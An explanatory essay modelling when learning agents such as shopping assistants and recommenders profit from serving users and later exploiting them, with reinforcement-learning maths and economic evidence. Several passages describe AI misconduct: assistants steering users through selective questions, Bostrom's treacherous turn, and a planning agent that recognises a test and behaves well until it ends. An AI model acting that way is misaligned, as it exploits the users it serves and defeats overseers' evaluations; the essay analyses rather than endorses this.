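# Can learning agents profitably shift from serving users to exploiting them?

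## What it means for a learning system to serve first and exploit later

A learning agent is a system whose behaviour changes with the results it gets, such as a pricing algorithm, a video recommender or a trained language model. A serve-then-exploit policy is one that serves people well while they can easily leave and takes more from them once they cannot, or do not. The system may learn that this policy is the most rewarding, or its owners may decide that for it.

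Suppose an online shop runs an assistant that asks customers what they need and recommends products. A new customer wants a kettle, and the assistant recommends the one in the shop that suits them best, a $25 model. Three years later, the same customer asks again with the same needs. By now the shop holds their address, card details and order history, and they have stopped comparing prices elsewhere. This time the assistant recommends a $45 kettle, which it describes accurately but which is no better for the customer and earns the shop four times as much.

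The customer is invented, but companies already sell through assistants of this kind. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) distinguishes assistance, where the AI narrows the options and the shopper chooses, from delegation, where the AI takes over more of the purchase. Amazon's Alexa for Shopping compares and recommends products, fills carts and makes routine purchases. Amazon's Shop Direct programme adds more than 100 million products from over 400,000 outside merchants, and tens of millions of them are eligible for its Buy for Me service. Some shoppers now hand over the step at which they would have noticed being steered to more expensive goods, though none of this is evidence that Amazon steers long-standing customers that way.

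### Serving, exploiting and ordinary charging

A learning system serves a user when it acts as the user would choose if fully informed, on terms the user would accept again. It exploits the user when it gains at the user's expense in a way the user would reject if informed and free to leave.

Both definitions depend on what a person would choose under better conditions, rather than on what the person did choose. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel et al., 2024) describes a similar distinction in the philosophy of well-being, between the preferences people reveal through behaviour and the "ideal" preferences they would have with full information and time to think. Buying the $45 kettle shows only that the customer preferred it to the other options they saw. The standard is hard to apply because nobody can observe an ideal preference directly, and people sometimes come to love things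 they would never have asked for. Some cases will stay disputable, such as a music service that leads a listener towards an unfamiliar style.

The words "free to leave" matter because a user may know that a service has got worse and stay anyway to avoid losing years of messages or contacts. Economists call such a loss a switching cost and the resulting state lock-in. An attached user, meaning one with a reason to stay even when treated worse, does not accept the new terms merely by staying.

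A more expensive recommendation isn't enough to show exploitation, since the customer's household may have grown or the expensive kettle may be the right one. An assistant can also exploit users without lying. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines an assistant that influences users' choices through the questions it asks. If the sponsored kettle is the fastest, the assistant asks about speed and never about noise. The user answers truthfully and the recommender follows the answer faithfully, but the user still ends up with the wrong kettle. The test used synthetic cases, so it shows that this mechanism is possible but doesn't measure losses to real shoppers. More generally, fact-checking an assistant would miss much of this influence because, as *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) points out, an answer can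 be accurate and balanced and still direct the user towards a commercially favoured action.

Ordinary charging can also give first and take later. Suppose a company offers a free month and announces that the service costs $10 a month afterwards. The user learns the price before becoming attached, can refuse it, and can cancel. The technology writer Cory Doctorow describes a different pattern in WPR's *From Amazon to Facebook and Google, here's how platforms can 'decay'*: online platforms attract users with very good deals and then alter those deals "in tiny ways that are hard to notice". His *Social Quitting* suggests a rough test, which is whether people would have joined if the later terms had been announced. Nobody would join a new platform that advertised unskippable ads, heavy surveillance and a feed full of strangers' posts, so a platform heading for those terms cannot announce them.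 The free month passes this test, but it would fail if the company later buried the cancel button, since no one agreed to that. A price in small print that few people read falls somewhere in between.

Exploitation also differs from plain failure. Gabriel and colleagues list several ways an assistant can go wrong, including favouring the developer at the user's expense, favouring itself at the user's expense, and harming the user with no benefit to anyone, as when the technology breaks. An assistant that recommends a discontinued kettle by mistake has served the user badly without exploiting them. Serving the user can still harm other people, even when the assistant does exactly what an informed user wants.

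The nearest legal counterpart to serving is the duty of loyalty, which requires a person who acts for someone else, such as a broker or a trustee, to put that person's interests first. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes the duty as a guard against agents who exploit their position. According to *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), no such duty currently covers chatbots, so a chatbot could put an advertiser ahead of its user without the user knowing. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) argues that developers of long-term assistants should owe this duty. Unlike a kettle, which is sold once as a finished product, an assistant provides continuing support, and the developer can change its behaviour, memory and persona after the user has come to rely on it. On Lange's account, a developer can breach the duty even when no user is worse off. Exploitation is narrower because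 it requires a loss to the user.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and observing what follows. The designer gives the system a number to increase instead of correct answers. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an imaginary video app. A programmer could write a fixed rule that shows recent videos on whichever topic the user most often watches to the end. With reinforcement learning, the programmer instead names a quantity, such as total watch time, and the algorithm tries recommendations, records how long people watch, and adjusts its rule accordingly. The same five terms describe the app and the shopping assistant.

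| Term | Meaning | In the shopping assistant |
|---|---|---|
| State | The situation, as far as the agent has information about it | Age of the account, past orders, how often the customer compares prices |
| Action | What the agent does in a given period | Recommending one kettle or the other |
| Reward | The number the algorithm works to increase | The shop's profit on the sale |
| Policy | The rule that says what the agent does in each state | Best-value kettle for new accounts, dearer kettle for old ones |
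| Discount factor | The weight, from 0 to 1, on the next period's reward relative to this period's | How much next month's profit counts against today's |

The agent's goal is the discounted sum of its rewards. Writing r₁, r₂, r₃ for the rewards in successive periods and γ for the discount factor, the sum is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

A $10 profit two periods from now counts as $8.10 (0.9 × 0.9 × $10) when γ is 0.9, and as $2.50 when γ is 0.5. A reward of 1 in every period, forever, adds up to 1/(1 − γ) after discounting, which is 10 for the patient agent with γ at 0.9 and 2 for the impatient one with γ at 0.5. When γ is 0, only today's sale counts, so the agent has no reason to give up profit now to keep a customer for later.

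The reward is whatever the designer chose to measure, and the user may want something else. Gilbert and colleagues observe that Twitter's users presumably do not visit the site to maximise their time on it. In the kettle case the reward is profit, and the customer's satisfaction affects the policy only through present and future sales.

A policy may also contain the whole shift from the start, in which case the rule in the table never changes and the customer moves from one state to another. Alternatively, the algorithm may serve everyone well at first and revise its rule as data come in. A customer could not tell which was happening. Either way, the agent can treat new and established customers differently only if its information distinguishes them. Deleting the account's age would not guarantee equal treatment, because a long order history reveals much the same thing.

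Researchers in this field also use "exploitation" in a technical sense that does not imply harm. It means choosing the action with the best results so far, in contrast to "exploration", which means trying actions whose results are still uncertain.

### Three routes to the shift

Managers can decide to shift from serving users to exploiting them. The American Prospect's *brown stage capitalism* (2025) says Google had to choose between degrading its search engine to raise advertising revenue and listening to Gomes, a respected executive. It demoted Gomes and appointed Raghavan instead. Managers need not have planned such a shift from the start. Doctorow's *No One Is the Enshittifier of Their Own Story* (2024) argues that technology managers always tried to take as much as they could, but the constraints on them weakened. Those constraints were competitors, regulators, users able to modify or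 block parts of a product, and employees willing to refuse the work. *How monopoly enshittified Amazon*, from Doctorow's site Pluralistic, argues that once treating customers worse became more profitable, it did not matter whether Amazon's founder had always been a cynic or sold out later. Doctorow argues from examples and does not measure how much each constraint mattered, but his argument shows why good intentions at the start are weak evidence about later conduct.

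An algorithm can also arrive at the policy by trial and error, without anyone intending it. Suppose the shopping assistant occasionally recommends the more expensive kettle to customers of every kind. New customers tend to leave, which removes their future purchases from the total, while established customers tend to buy and come back. If the algorithm tracks these results separately, it will recommend the expensive kettle more often to established customers and less often to new ones. No engineer wrote a rule about loyalty, and the managers may see only that profits are rising. The algorithm doesn't need to be selfish either. *Governing AI Agents* notes that legal scholars firmly reject the idea of AI agents acting out of self-interest, but finds that such agents still often fail to act in their users' interests.

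In practice, it can be hard to separate what managers decide from what an algorithm learns. Gilbert and colleagues use the phrase "human-driven RL" to describe how companies deploy an algorithm, look at the metrics and deploy a revised one, with staff carrying out the trial and error. Doctorow, drawing on the work of the scholar Veena Dubal, describes how Uber's automated pay system offers more to drivers who turn down many jobs. As the better pay makes them less choosy and they give up other work, the system lowers its offers in small steps. This broadly follows the serve-then-exploit pattern, with drivers in the place of customers. But Doctorow's account does not establish whether someone designed the sequence or whether it emerged from a system adjusting pay to acceptance rates, and a driver would experience both in the same way.

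The remaining possibility is an agent that understands its situation and plans the shift. It would understand its users, how hard leaving will become for them, and its own future opportunities, and it would give good advice now because that leads to dependence later. The philosopher Bostrom describes a related "treacherous turn" in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from a 2014 book. In that scenario, an AI cooperates while it is weak and pursues its own goals without warning once it is strong enough. A shift that managers decide on, or that a system finds by trial and error, needs no hidden aim at the outset. Bostrom allows that a treacherous turn may not need one either. An AI built to make its sponsor happy might do ordinary good work until it discovers a more direct method, such as electrodes in the sponsor's brain.

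The evidence an investigator might find depends on how the shift to exploitation came about. If managers decided on it, they may have left memos and meeting notes. If the system learned it by trial and error, there may be no instruction to find, only a pattern in who received which recommendation. A planning agent could make even that pattern misleading by recognising a test and behaving well until it ends.

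### Origins of the idea and the conditions behind it

Economists studied this pattern long before anyone applied it to software. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled people who build a reputation through reliable service and asked when exploiting that reputation becomes profitable. Klemperer (1987), in *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs*, showed how firms compete hard for customers early because those customers will later be expensive for rivals to lure away. Doctorow coined "enshittification" in 2022 for the decline of platforms that first attract users and then extract value from them, though The American Prospect points out that the practice was already familiar.

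These strands suggest that whether the kettle shop gains or loses from the shift depends largely on the following conditions.

- The agent's patience. A low discount factor makes early generosity look like a waste, while a high one gives weight both to the profit from later exploitation and to the sales lost when customers leave.
- The cost of leaving. A shopper can open another website in seconds. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) expects leaving a general-purpose assistant to be harder than leaving a website, because the assistant may have learned about its user over years.
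- Reputation. Overcharging one established customer costs little if nobody else hears of it, and a great deal if new customers do.
- The way users learn. Someone who judges the assistant by its whole record may go on trusting it for a long time after the advice has turned bad.
- Who pays. If kettle makers pay for placement, the shop can profit from a recommendation that leaves the customer worse off, even at an unchanged price.
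- The power to change what users want. An assistant that can persuade its customers to care about features only expensive kettles have does not need to wait for them to become attached.

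## When exploiting a user pays more than serving one

Steering an established customer to the $45 kettle earns the shop more on each sale but makes that customer more likely to leave. A small model can show which effect is larger. It is only an illustration, because it uses invented numbers and follows a single user, at first without rivals or word of mouth.

### The profit condition

In each period the agent either serves the user or exploits them. If it serves, it earns s, and the user leaves for good with probability qₛ. If it exploits, it earns a larger amount, e, and the user leaves with a higher probability, qₑ.

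Suppose the agent always serves, and call the discounted sum of its expected rewards V. It earns s now. With probability 1 − qₛ the user is still there next period, and the agent is back where it started, with V still to come. The discount factor γ reduces the weight of that future, so

V = s + γ(1 − qₛ)V, and therefore V = s / (1 − γ(1 − qₛ)).

By the same reasoning, always exploiting is worth e / (1 − γ(1 − qₑ)).

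Businesses know a close relative of this formula as customer lifetime value. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Real Value of Customer Loyalty* reports that a 2001 working paper by Gupta and Lehmann recommends the measure for decisions well beyond marketing. Marketing Dictionary's *Customer Lifetime Value* describes it as the margin, or the profit a customer brings in per period, times a multiple that depends on the retention rate and the discount rate. That formula takes retention as given, whereas here it depends on how the agent treats the user. *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) makes the same change to a standard model of recommenders, in which the system's choices affect its rewards but not how long users stay.

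Exploiting pays more than serving when

e/s > (1 − γ(1 − qₑ)) / (1 − γ(1 − qₛ)).

When γ is 0, the right-hand side is 1, so an agent that gives the future no weight exploits whenever doing so raises its immediate profit. As γ approaches 1, the right-hand side rises towards qₑ/qₛ. A fully patient agent therefore exploits only if e/s exceeds qₑ/qₛ, meaning that exploitation raises the profit per period by a larger factor than it raises the departure rate. A user who leaves with probability q in each period stays for 1/q periods on average, so the undiscounted total profit is s/qₛ from serving and e/qₑ from exploiting. If the more expensive kettle triples the shop's profit per period, a fully patient shop would recommend it if customers then left twice as fast, but not if they left five times as fast.

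### A worked example

Suppose an agent earns 1 per period from serving a user and 3 from exploiting one. Each period, a served user leaves with probability 0.01. An exploited user leaves with probability 0.30 if free and 0.05 if attached. A free user who is served and stays has a 0.1 chance each period of becoming attached, and attachment is permanent. Exploited free users do not become attached.

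The agent can choose among three policies for a newcomer, who starts out free. At a discount factor of 0.95, exploiting immediately is worth 3 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.70), or about 9.0, while serving forever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.99), or about 16.8.

Serving first and exploiting later takes two steps to value. Exploiting a user who is already attached is worth 3 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.95), or about 30.8. Call the value of a free user under this policy F. The agent earns 1 now, and the user stays with probability 0.99. A user who stays is attached next period with probability 0.1, and then worth 30.8, or still free with probability 0.9, and worth F again:

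F = 1 + 0.95 × 0.99 × (0.1 × 30.8 + 0.9 × F)

This gives F ≈ 25.4, so serving and then exploiting is by far the best of the three policies. Other discount factors give a different ranking.

| Discount factor | Exploit at once | Serve, then exploit | Serve for ever | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.0 | Exploit at once |
| 0.85 | 7.4 | 9.5 | 6.3 | Serve, then exploit |
| 0.95 | 9.0 | 25.4 | 16.8 | Serve, then exploit |
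| 0.995 | 9.9 | 56.4 | 66.9 | Serve for ever |

When the discount factor γ is below about 0.80, the agent does best by exploiting newcomers immediately, because they take too long to become attached. Between 0.80 and 0.99, it does best by serving them until they are attached and then exploiting them. Above 0.99, it does best by serving them forever. The upper boundary is γ = 2/2.02, where 3 / (1 − 0.95γ) equals 1 / (1 − 0.99γ).

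An agent therefore serves users first and exploits them later only if it is moderately patient. Such an agent will wait about ten periods for a user to become attached, but it gives too little weight to the years of business it loses by exploiting them afterwards. A fully patient agent counts those years in full and keeps serving, because it would earn a total of 100 from an attached user by serving and 60 by exploiting.

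The prospect of exploiting users later also improves how the agent treats newcomers. If nobody ever became attached, the agent would exploit newcomers at any discount factor up to 0.88. Between 0.80 and 0.88, it serves them only because it can exploit them later.

A general theorem explains these boundaries. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, set out the proof for any problem with finitely many states and actions. The value of each policy is a ratio of two polynomials in the discount factor, so the values of two policies are either equal everywhere or cross finitely many times. The range of discount factors therefore splits into finitely many segments, each with its own best policy (*Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, 2026). Above the last crossing, the best policy stops changing.

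The theorem does not guarantee that the last segment is good for users. If attached users left at a rate of 0.03 under exploitation instead of 0.05, exploiting them would triple both the profit and the departure rate. The serve-for-ever segment would disappear, and an agent with any discount factor below 1 would exploit them.

### How patient companies are

If a period is a month, a discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to an interest rate of about 12.7% a year. Gormsen and Huber (2023), in *Corporate Discount Rates*, collected the rates of return on new investments that managers of large companies said they required, in conference calls between 2002 and 2021. The average was 15.7% a year, or a monthly discount factor of 0.988, just inside the serve-then-exploit range. Some of these rates are high because companies leave overhead costs out of their project forecasts and require a higher return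 to make up for it. Among companies that clearly counted all overhead, the average was 11.4%, or 0.991 a month, and at that rate the best policy in the example is to serve forever.

Real companies therefore fall on both sides of the boundary, and the example cannot predict what a typical one would do. Companies are also less patient than their investors require. The same managers put their cost of capital, the return their lenders and shareholders demand, at 8.4% on average. At that rate, the company in the example would also serve users forever. Gormsen and Huber (2025) find in *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment* that most companies change the return they require on investments less than once every five years, so cheaper capital may take a long time to make a company more patient.

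Exploiting newcomers immediately, however, would make financial sense only for a business that required a return of more than 1,000% a year. A business might do this if it expected to disappear soon, but ordinary financial pressure would hardly be enough.

The weight a learning algorithm gives to future rewards, set by its discount factor, need not match how much its owner values the future. Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that in some applications engineers set the discount factor only to make training stable or to ensure that it converges. A company that plans decades ahead could therefore run a system that gives almost no weight to next year's rewards.

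The departure rates matter at least as much as patience. If attached users in the example left at a rate of 0.10 under exploitation instead of 0.05, the upper boundary would fall from 0.99 to about 0.97, and a company with the average required return would keep serving users forever. Figures for AI assistants are rough. *State of Consumer AI 2025* (2025), a review by the investment firm a16z, reports that 68% of ChatGPT's paying users and 57% of Gemini's were still paying by month 12. That equals a constant departure rate of about 3% a month for ChatGPT and 5% for Gemini. These rates include people who left for any reason, so we can't infer from them how many more would leave if the assistant started to exploit its users.

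A company may be unable to tell from its usage data how quickly users would leave if it exploited them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) analyses a platform that makes its content more compulsive and less useful. It finds that use can rise steadily while users become worse off, until they abruptly quit altogether. A platform that relied on session length would see nothing wrong until then, and might greatly underestimate the departure rate.

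### Recognising attached users

The agent in the example can tell exactly when a user becomes attached, but real systems have to guess. In the model of Ben-Porat and colleagues, the recommender doesn't at first know a user's type and can infer it only from responses to its recommendations. A bad recommendation may drive the user away. In a survey of research on switching costs, the economists Farrell and Klemperer note that companies can struggle to tell old customers from new ones when both buy the same product.

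Suppose the agent knows only the age of each account and must pick one age at which to switch from serving to exploiting. With a discount factor of 0.95, the best choice is to switch after 14 periods. By then 77% of the remaining users are attached, and the agent loses many of the others soon after the switch. This policy is worth 20.6 per newcomer, compared with 25.4 with perfect recognition and 16.8 from always serving. If the agent had to treat all users alike at all times, it would serve, because always exploiting is worth only 9.0. Even crude information about users can therefore make the shift profitable.

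### Warnings to others and the end of the relationship

Mistreated users may warn other people, which the model has so far left out. Suppose each period of exploitation costs the agent some profit from newcomers who hear about it and stay away. With a discount factor of 0.95, exploiting an attached user stops paying once that cost exceeds 1.36 per period, about two-thirds of the extra 2 that exploitation brings in. Whether the cost is that high depends on how word of mouth and public records spread.

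The agent may also lose its position before the user leaves. If the owner replaces it with probability 0.05 each period, and it gives no weight to its successor's earnings, its discount factor is effectively multiplied by 0.95. For a very patient agent, this lowers the factor from 0.995 to about 0.945, and its best policy changes from serving forever to serving and then exploiting. Managers who expect to change jobs soon have a similar incentive if their bonus depends only on profits earned before they leave.

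A known end date has a stronger effect. In the last period, the agent has no future business to protect, so exploiting the user is always more profitable than serving them. In the period before that, it has very little to protect, and the same reasoning applies to earlier periods. With a discount factor of 0.995, the agent would serve an attached user until 45 periods remain, then exploit them. If a period is a month, the exploitation begins almost four years before the service closes.

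### Users who get used to worse treatment

In the example, exploitation drives users away for as long as it lasts. People may instead object when a service gets worse and then get used to it. *Social Attention and The Provider's Dilemma* (Aperjis and Huberman, 2010) models a website with an established audience that adds advertisements or fees in steps. Some users leave at each step. Those who stay adapt fully before the next step, and nobody leaves between steps.

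For a given step size, the site should take another step as long as the gain in revenue per user outweighs the share of users it loses. For example, if revenue per user is proportional to the fee and the next step would raise the fee by 10%, the site should take it as long as at least 91% of users would stay. This rule doesn't depend on the discount factor, so even a fully patient site would take the step, because it loses some users once but permanently earns more from the rest.

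Aperjis and Huberman consider a case with a discount factor of 0.9, in which few users leave over a small fee increase and most leave over a large one. The site does best with 26 increases of about $0.20 each, ending with a fee of a little over $5. By then only about 37% of the original users remain, but they bring in about $1.90 per period for every user the site began with. If limited to one increase, the site would do best to charge about $0.71, which would keep 61% of users and bring in about $0.43 by the same measure.

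This result is theoretical and doesn't measure how people behave. If users adapt only partly, so that earlier increases make them more likely to leave over later ones, the site should stop sooner. But the result shows how much the range in which the shop serves users forever, in the worked example, depends on users continuing to mind worse treatment. If established customers stop noticing that the shop's recommendations have got worse, making the shop more patient will not protect them.

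### Profit after attachment and profit from the start

Exploiting users can be more profitable than serving them when the comparison covers only people who have already signed up, but less profitable when it also includes those who stay away because they expect bad treatment. Subscriptions provide evidence on both comparisons.

*Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) used payment-card records to study profit from customers who had already signed up for ten large American subscription services, including entertainment, security and newspapers. When a bank replaces a card, the subscriber usually has to enter the new details to keep the service, and so must decide whether they still want it. The share of original subscribers still paying fell by about 2 percentage points in ordinary months, but by about 8 points a month around a card replacement. Many people had evidently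 been paying for subscriptions they would cancel once they had to decide.

Einav and colleagues then estimated how much revenue the services gained because subscribers failed to cancel. The gain averaged 87% if the cause was inattention, with a range of 14% to 230% across the ten services, and 120% if the cause was the effort of cancelling. These estimates suggest how much a company can earn from customers who stay by default, though automatic renewal is not exploitation in itself and many people find it convenient. The calculation holds the initial pool of subscribers fixed and assumes that people sign up without considering that they may forget to cancel.

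*Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia* (Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain, 2026) tested that assumption with 1.4 million readers who reached the paywall of a large European newspaper. The newspaper offered each reader a cheap or free trial of two or four weeks. For some readers, chosen at random, the trial became a paid subscription unless they cancelled, while for the others it ended unless they renewed.

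Including automatic renewal in the trial offer reduced the number of readers who took out any subscription during the trial period by 35%, and the total number who ever subscribed over 20 months by 23%. This loss is not visible among people who accepted the trial, because the share of them who went on to pay for at least a month was 1,200% higher with automatic renewal. Readers offered automatic renewal subscribed more in the first months after the trial, but less after about a year. Miller and colleagues estimate that roughly half of readers were prone to leaving an unwanted subscription running, and that between 83% and 92% of those people knew this about themselves.

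Because this experiment was randomised and included people who never signed up, it is much better evidence on profit from the start than any comparison among existing customers. But it covers only one newspaper, and profit may not fall by the same proportion as the number of subscribers. Readers could also see the renewal terms before they accepted. Shoppers get no warning that an assistant's recommendations will get worse in three years, so fewer of them are likely to stay away.

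In the worked example, with a discount factor of 0.95, a newcomer is worth 25.4 to the agent if it serves and then exploits them, and 16.8 if it serves them forever. The shift is therefore profitable from the start only if it deters fewer than about 34% of newcomers, assuming that the people it deters are typical. Competition can reduce the gain further if rivals force the agent to attract newcomers with discounts funded by its later profits.

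If more than 34% would stay away, the shop would earn more if newcomers could rely on it to serve them for ever. But once a customer is attached, exploiting them is worth 30.8 to the shop and serving them only 16.8, so newcomers have good reason to doubt a mere promise. Farrell and Klemperer call this inability to commit to future prices the core assumption of research on switching costs. They add that a binding promise about price does not easily solve the problem, because a company can exploit its customers through low quality instead, as the kettle shop would if it froze its prices but still recommended the wrong kettle.

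## How a learning algorithm could find the policy

The agent in the worked example was given every departure rate. A learning algorithm starts without these rates and has to learn from its own results that it is profitable to serve newcomers and exploit attached users. To learn this without instructions, it needs a reward that includes later profit, data that show which users are attached, some trials of exploiting attached users, and enough user histories to estimate how those trials affect later profit.

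A learning algorithm can account for later profit through the discount factor, or through a reward that includes an early sign that a customer will come back. Companies often already have the data, such as account age, linked accounts and stored history. They can also buy predictions. Shmueli and Tafti (2020), in *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*, cite a Google Analytics service that estimates how likely a recently active user is to stay away for the next seven days. In car insurance, *Customer Price Sensitivities in Competitive Automobile Insurance Markets* (2021) used customer records to plan three years of renewal offers for 10,073 policyholders, while holding the overall departure rate to the level expected under the insurer's actual offers. The most profitable plan concentrated on customers who reacted little to a higher premium and were cheap to insure.

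Predicting who will stay doesn't fully measure attachment, though, because someone who never leaves a good service may leave a bad one immediately. A shop that has always served its customers has no record of what they do when it stops, so the algorithm has to try exploitation on some of them. It then has to wait to see how many leave, because the extra profit arrives with the sale and the departures come later.

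### Q-learning on the worked example

Q-learning is a standard reinforcement learning method that needs no advance knowledge of how users behave. It keeps a table with one number for each pair of state and action. That number, Q, is the current estimate of the total discounted profit from taking the action now and the best-looking actions afterwards. After each period the algorithm corrects one entry:

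Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the user's state, a the action, r the reward that followed, and s′ the user's next state. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in that next state, and it counts as zero if the user has left. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one result moves the estimate.

The example's rewards are again 1 for serving and 3 for exploiting. Here γ is 0.95, α is 0.1, and every entry in the table starts at zero. The algorithm exploits a newcomer, who leaves, so the entry for exploiting free users rises to 0.1 × 3, or 0.3. It serves the next newcomer, who stays but is still free. That outcome is worth 1 + 0.95 × 0.3, or 1.285, so the entry for serving free users rises to 0.1 × 1.285, or about 0.13. So far, the estimated value of exploiting free users is more than twice that of serving them.

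When the algorithm first exploits an attached user, it receives a reward of 3 and the user stays, which moves the entry for exploiting attached users to 0.3. The second user also stays, and this result is worth 3 + 0.95 × 0.3, so the entry moves to 0.60. On average, the entry is nine-tenths of the way to its final value of 30.8 after about 235 trials. From then on, whenever a newcomer responds to good service by becoming attached, the algorithm records a result worth about 30 for having served them. No one has to program in the value of attachment, because the updates pass value back from the later state to the earlier action.

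With enough trials of every action, and a learning rate that shrinks over time, the table settles at these values:

| Discount factor | Serve a free user | Exploit a free user | Serve an attached user | Exploit an attached user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.95 | 25.4 | 19.9 | 29.9 | 30.8 |
| 0.995 | 66.9 | 49.6 | 66.9 | 66.2 |

(Exploiting a free user shows 19.9 at a discount factor of 0.95, rather than the 9.0 from exploiting at once and for ever, because each entry assumes that the agent goes back to its best policy after one action.)

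With a discount factor of 0.95, the algorithm finds the serve-then-exploit policy, and with 0.995 it serves everyone. With a discount factor of 0, the second half of the update disappears, and each entry is just the average immediate reward. The algorithm then exploits both free and attached users, because the entries don't reflect the future reward lost when a user leaves.

Short-sightedness therefore stops an algorithm from investing in users but not from exploiting them. In the example, an algorithm with a discount factor of 0 creates no attached users, but it may inherit some. Suppose the kettle shop's staff gave honest advice for ten years and the shop then hands recommendations to a short-sighted algorithm. The shop's old customers experience good service followed by exploitation, although nobody planned that sequence and the algorithm did not learn it.

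The table also shows that exploiting and serving attached users can be close in value. At 0.95, exploiting one for a single period is worth only 0.83 more than serving them, while one exploited user's departure lowers the estimate by about 2.8 at a learning rate of 0.1. An algorithm that kept adjusting its estimates this much after single results would repeatedly reverse its choice. Even if it already had the correct value of an attached user in later periods, it would need about 280 trials of each action before the gap reached two standard errors, a common threshold for telling a difference from chance.

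### Many users but only one reputation

A shop with 10,000 attached customers can collect those trials in a month. It tries the expensive kettle on 300 of them and, at the example's rates, loses about 15 customers instead of the 3 it would have lost anyway. It can then apply what it learns to the other 9,700.

Silver, Newnham and colleagues (2013), in *Concurrent Reinforcement Learning from Customer Interactions*, studied this situation, in which a company deals with many customers at once and wants to maximise something like revenue or loyalty. They stress that the algorithm must learn from relationships still in progress, so that what it learns from one customer improves its treatment of the others. The Q-learning update does this because it corrects an entry after every period instead of waiting for the customer to leave. Guo and Brunskill (2015), in *Concurrent PAC RL*, prove that an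 agent acting in many copies of the same decision problem can learn faster in proportion to the number of copies. The speedup also holds when the copies differ, provided they come from a limited set of types. Free and attached users are roughly such types.

A learning algorithm can't run many such trials on a company's reputation. The company has only one reputation, which changes slowly, and every customer shares it, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. If a trial destroys that reputation, the algorithm gets a single data point, and the company may not survive long enough to use it. A small test doesn't help much either. Exploiting 3% of customers shows how they react while almost everyone else still says the company is honest. Customers may react quite differently if the company exploits them all.

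The table also omits the profit lost when people are put off becoming users, because each entry adds up profit from one user. If an exploited customer warns a friend, who then never signs up, no entry records the loss. A per-user learner will therefore measure the gain from lock-in fairly well but miss most of the damage to reputation, which biases it towards exploitation. A manager, or an agent that can plan, could at least consider how other companies lost their customers' trust.

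A software supplier might be better placed than any one shop to find the policy. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) cites a finding that 27% of companies selling repricing software, which adjusts merchants' prices automatically, report that their algorithms are self-learning. If such a company pooled results from thousands of merchants, it could learn from what happened to each merchant's reputation, even when a merchant was ruined.

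### Long-term incentives in short-sighted learners

Setting the discount factor to 0 may not rule out the investment half of the policy, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive hidden when a learner behaves as though it did not exist, and they asked what can make a learner start to act on a hidden incentive.

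Krueger and colleagues' simplest reinforcement learning test has two actions, "cooperate" and "defect". Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a point, so it resembles serving a newcomer. A learner with a discount factor of 0 should always defect, and learners trained in the ordinary way almost always did. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%. With large populations, the learners often came to cooperate. None of them looked ahead, but those that happened to cooperate soon earned higher rewards, and the outer loop copied them. Larger populations and more frequent selection made cooperation more likely.

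Ordinary Q-learning could also fail. With a discount factor of 0 and no outer loop, it kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs, because it mistook correlation for effect. When a learner mostly repeats its last action, its cooperation usually follows cooperation, which gives a reward of 0, and its defection usually follows defection, which gives −½. Cooperation therefore gets the higher estimated value, even when only the present reward counts.

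In a toy news recommender, where articles changed users' interests and their loyalty to the service, the outer loop improved accuracy but also made users change faster. This effect appeared only among learners that already predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly. Rotating learners between copies of the environment suppressed the long-term behaviour in the simple tests but not in the recommender.

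These problems are tiny and artificial, and none of them contains attached users. But they show that the discount factor written in the code does not determine how far ahead a trained system effectively looks. In the worked example, a short-sighted learner lacks only a reason to serve newcomers, and this kind of selection could supply one.

Companies run their own outer loop of testing and retraining, which Gilbert and colleagues call "human-driven RL". A company may choose between versions with an A/B test, which shows each version to a randomly chosen group of users. The loop's time horizon then depends on how long the test lasts and what it measures.

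Suppose the periods in the worked example are months and the company keeps whichever version earns more in total during the test. Among attached users, the version that exploits earns three times as much in the first month, and the version that serves doesn't catch up until month 90. Among newcomers, serving overtakes exploiting in month 11. One-month tests would therefore lead the company to exploit everybody. Year-long tests would lead it to serve newcomers and exploit attached users, however patient its owners are, because the loss from exploiting attached users takes seven and a half years to show. The company could correct the error by also counting the expected future value of the users who remain at the end of a test, but it would need some basis for estimating that value.

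### Recommenders trained for retention

Recommender companies have met this measurement problem, and many now train their systems on signs that users will return. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, describe the system at Pinterest, a service for finding and saving images. They explain that a company can't easily use retention itself as the reward because return visits are rare and come late, and it is hard to tell which of many earlier recommendations caused one.

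Wang and colleagues looked instead for behaviour within a visit that predicts later use. Among people who had been active on at most one day in each of the two previous weeks, roughly 4% went on to be active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. Saving images and following chains of related images predicted this increase. Skimming many topics also seemed to predict it at first, but was associated with a lower chance of an increase once they adjusted for how much each person had been shown.

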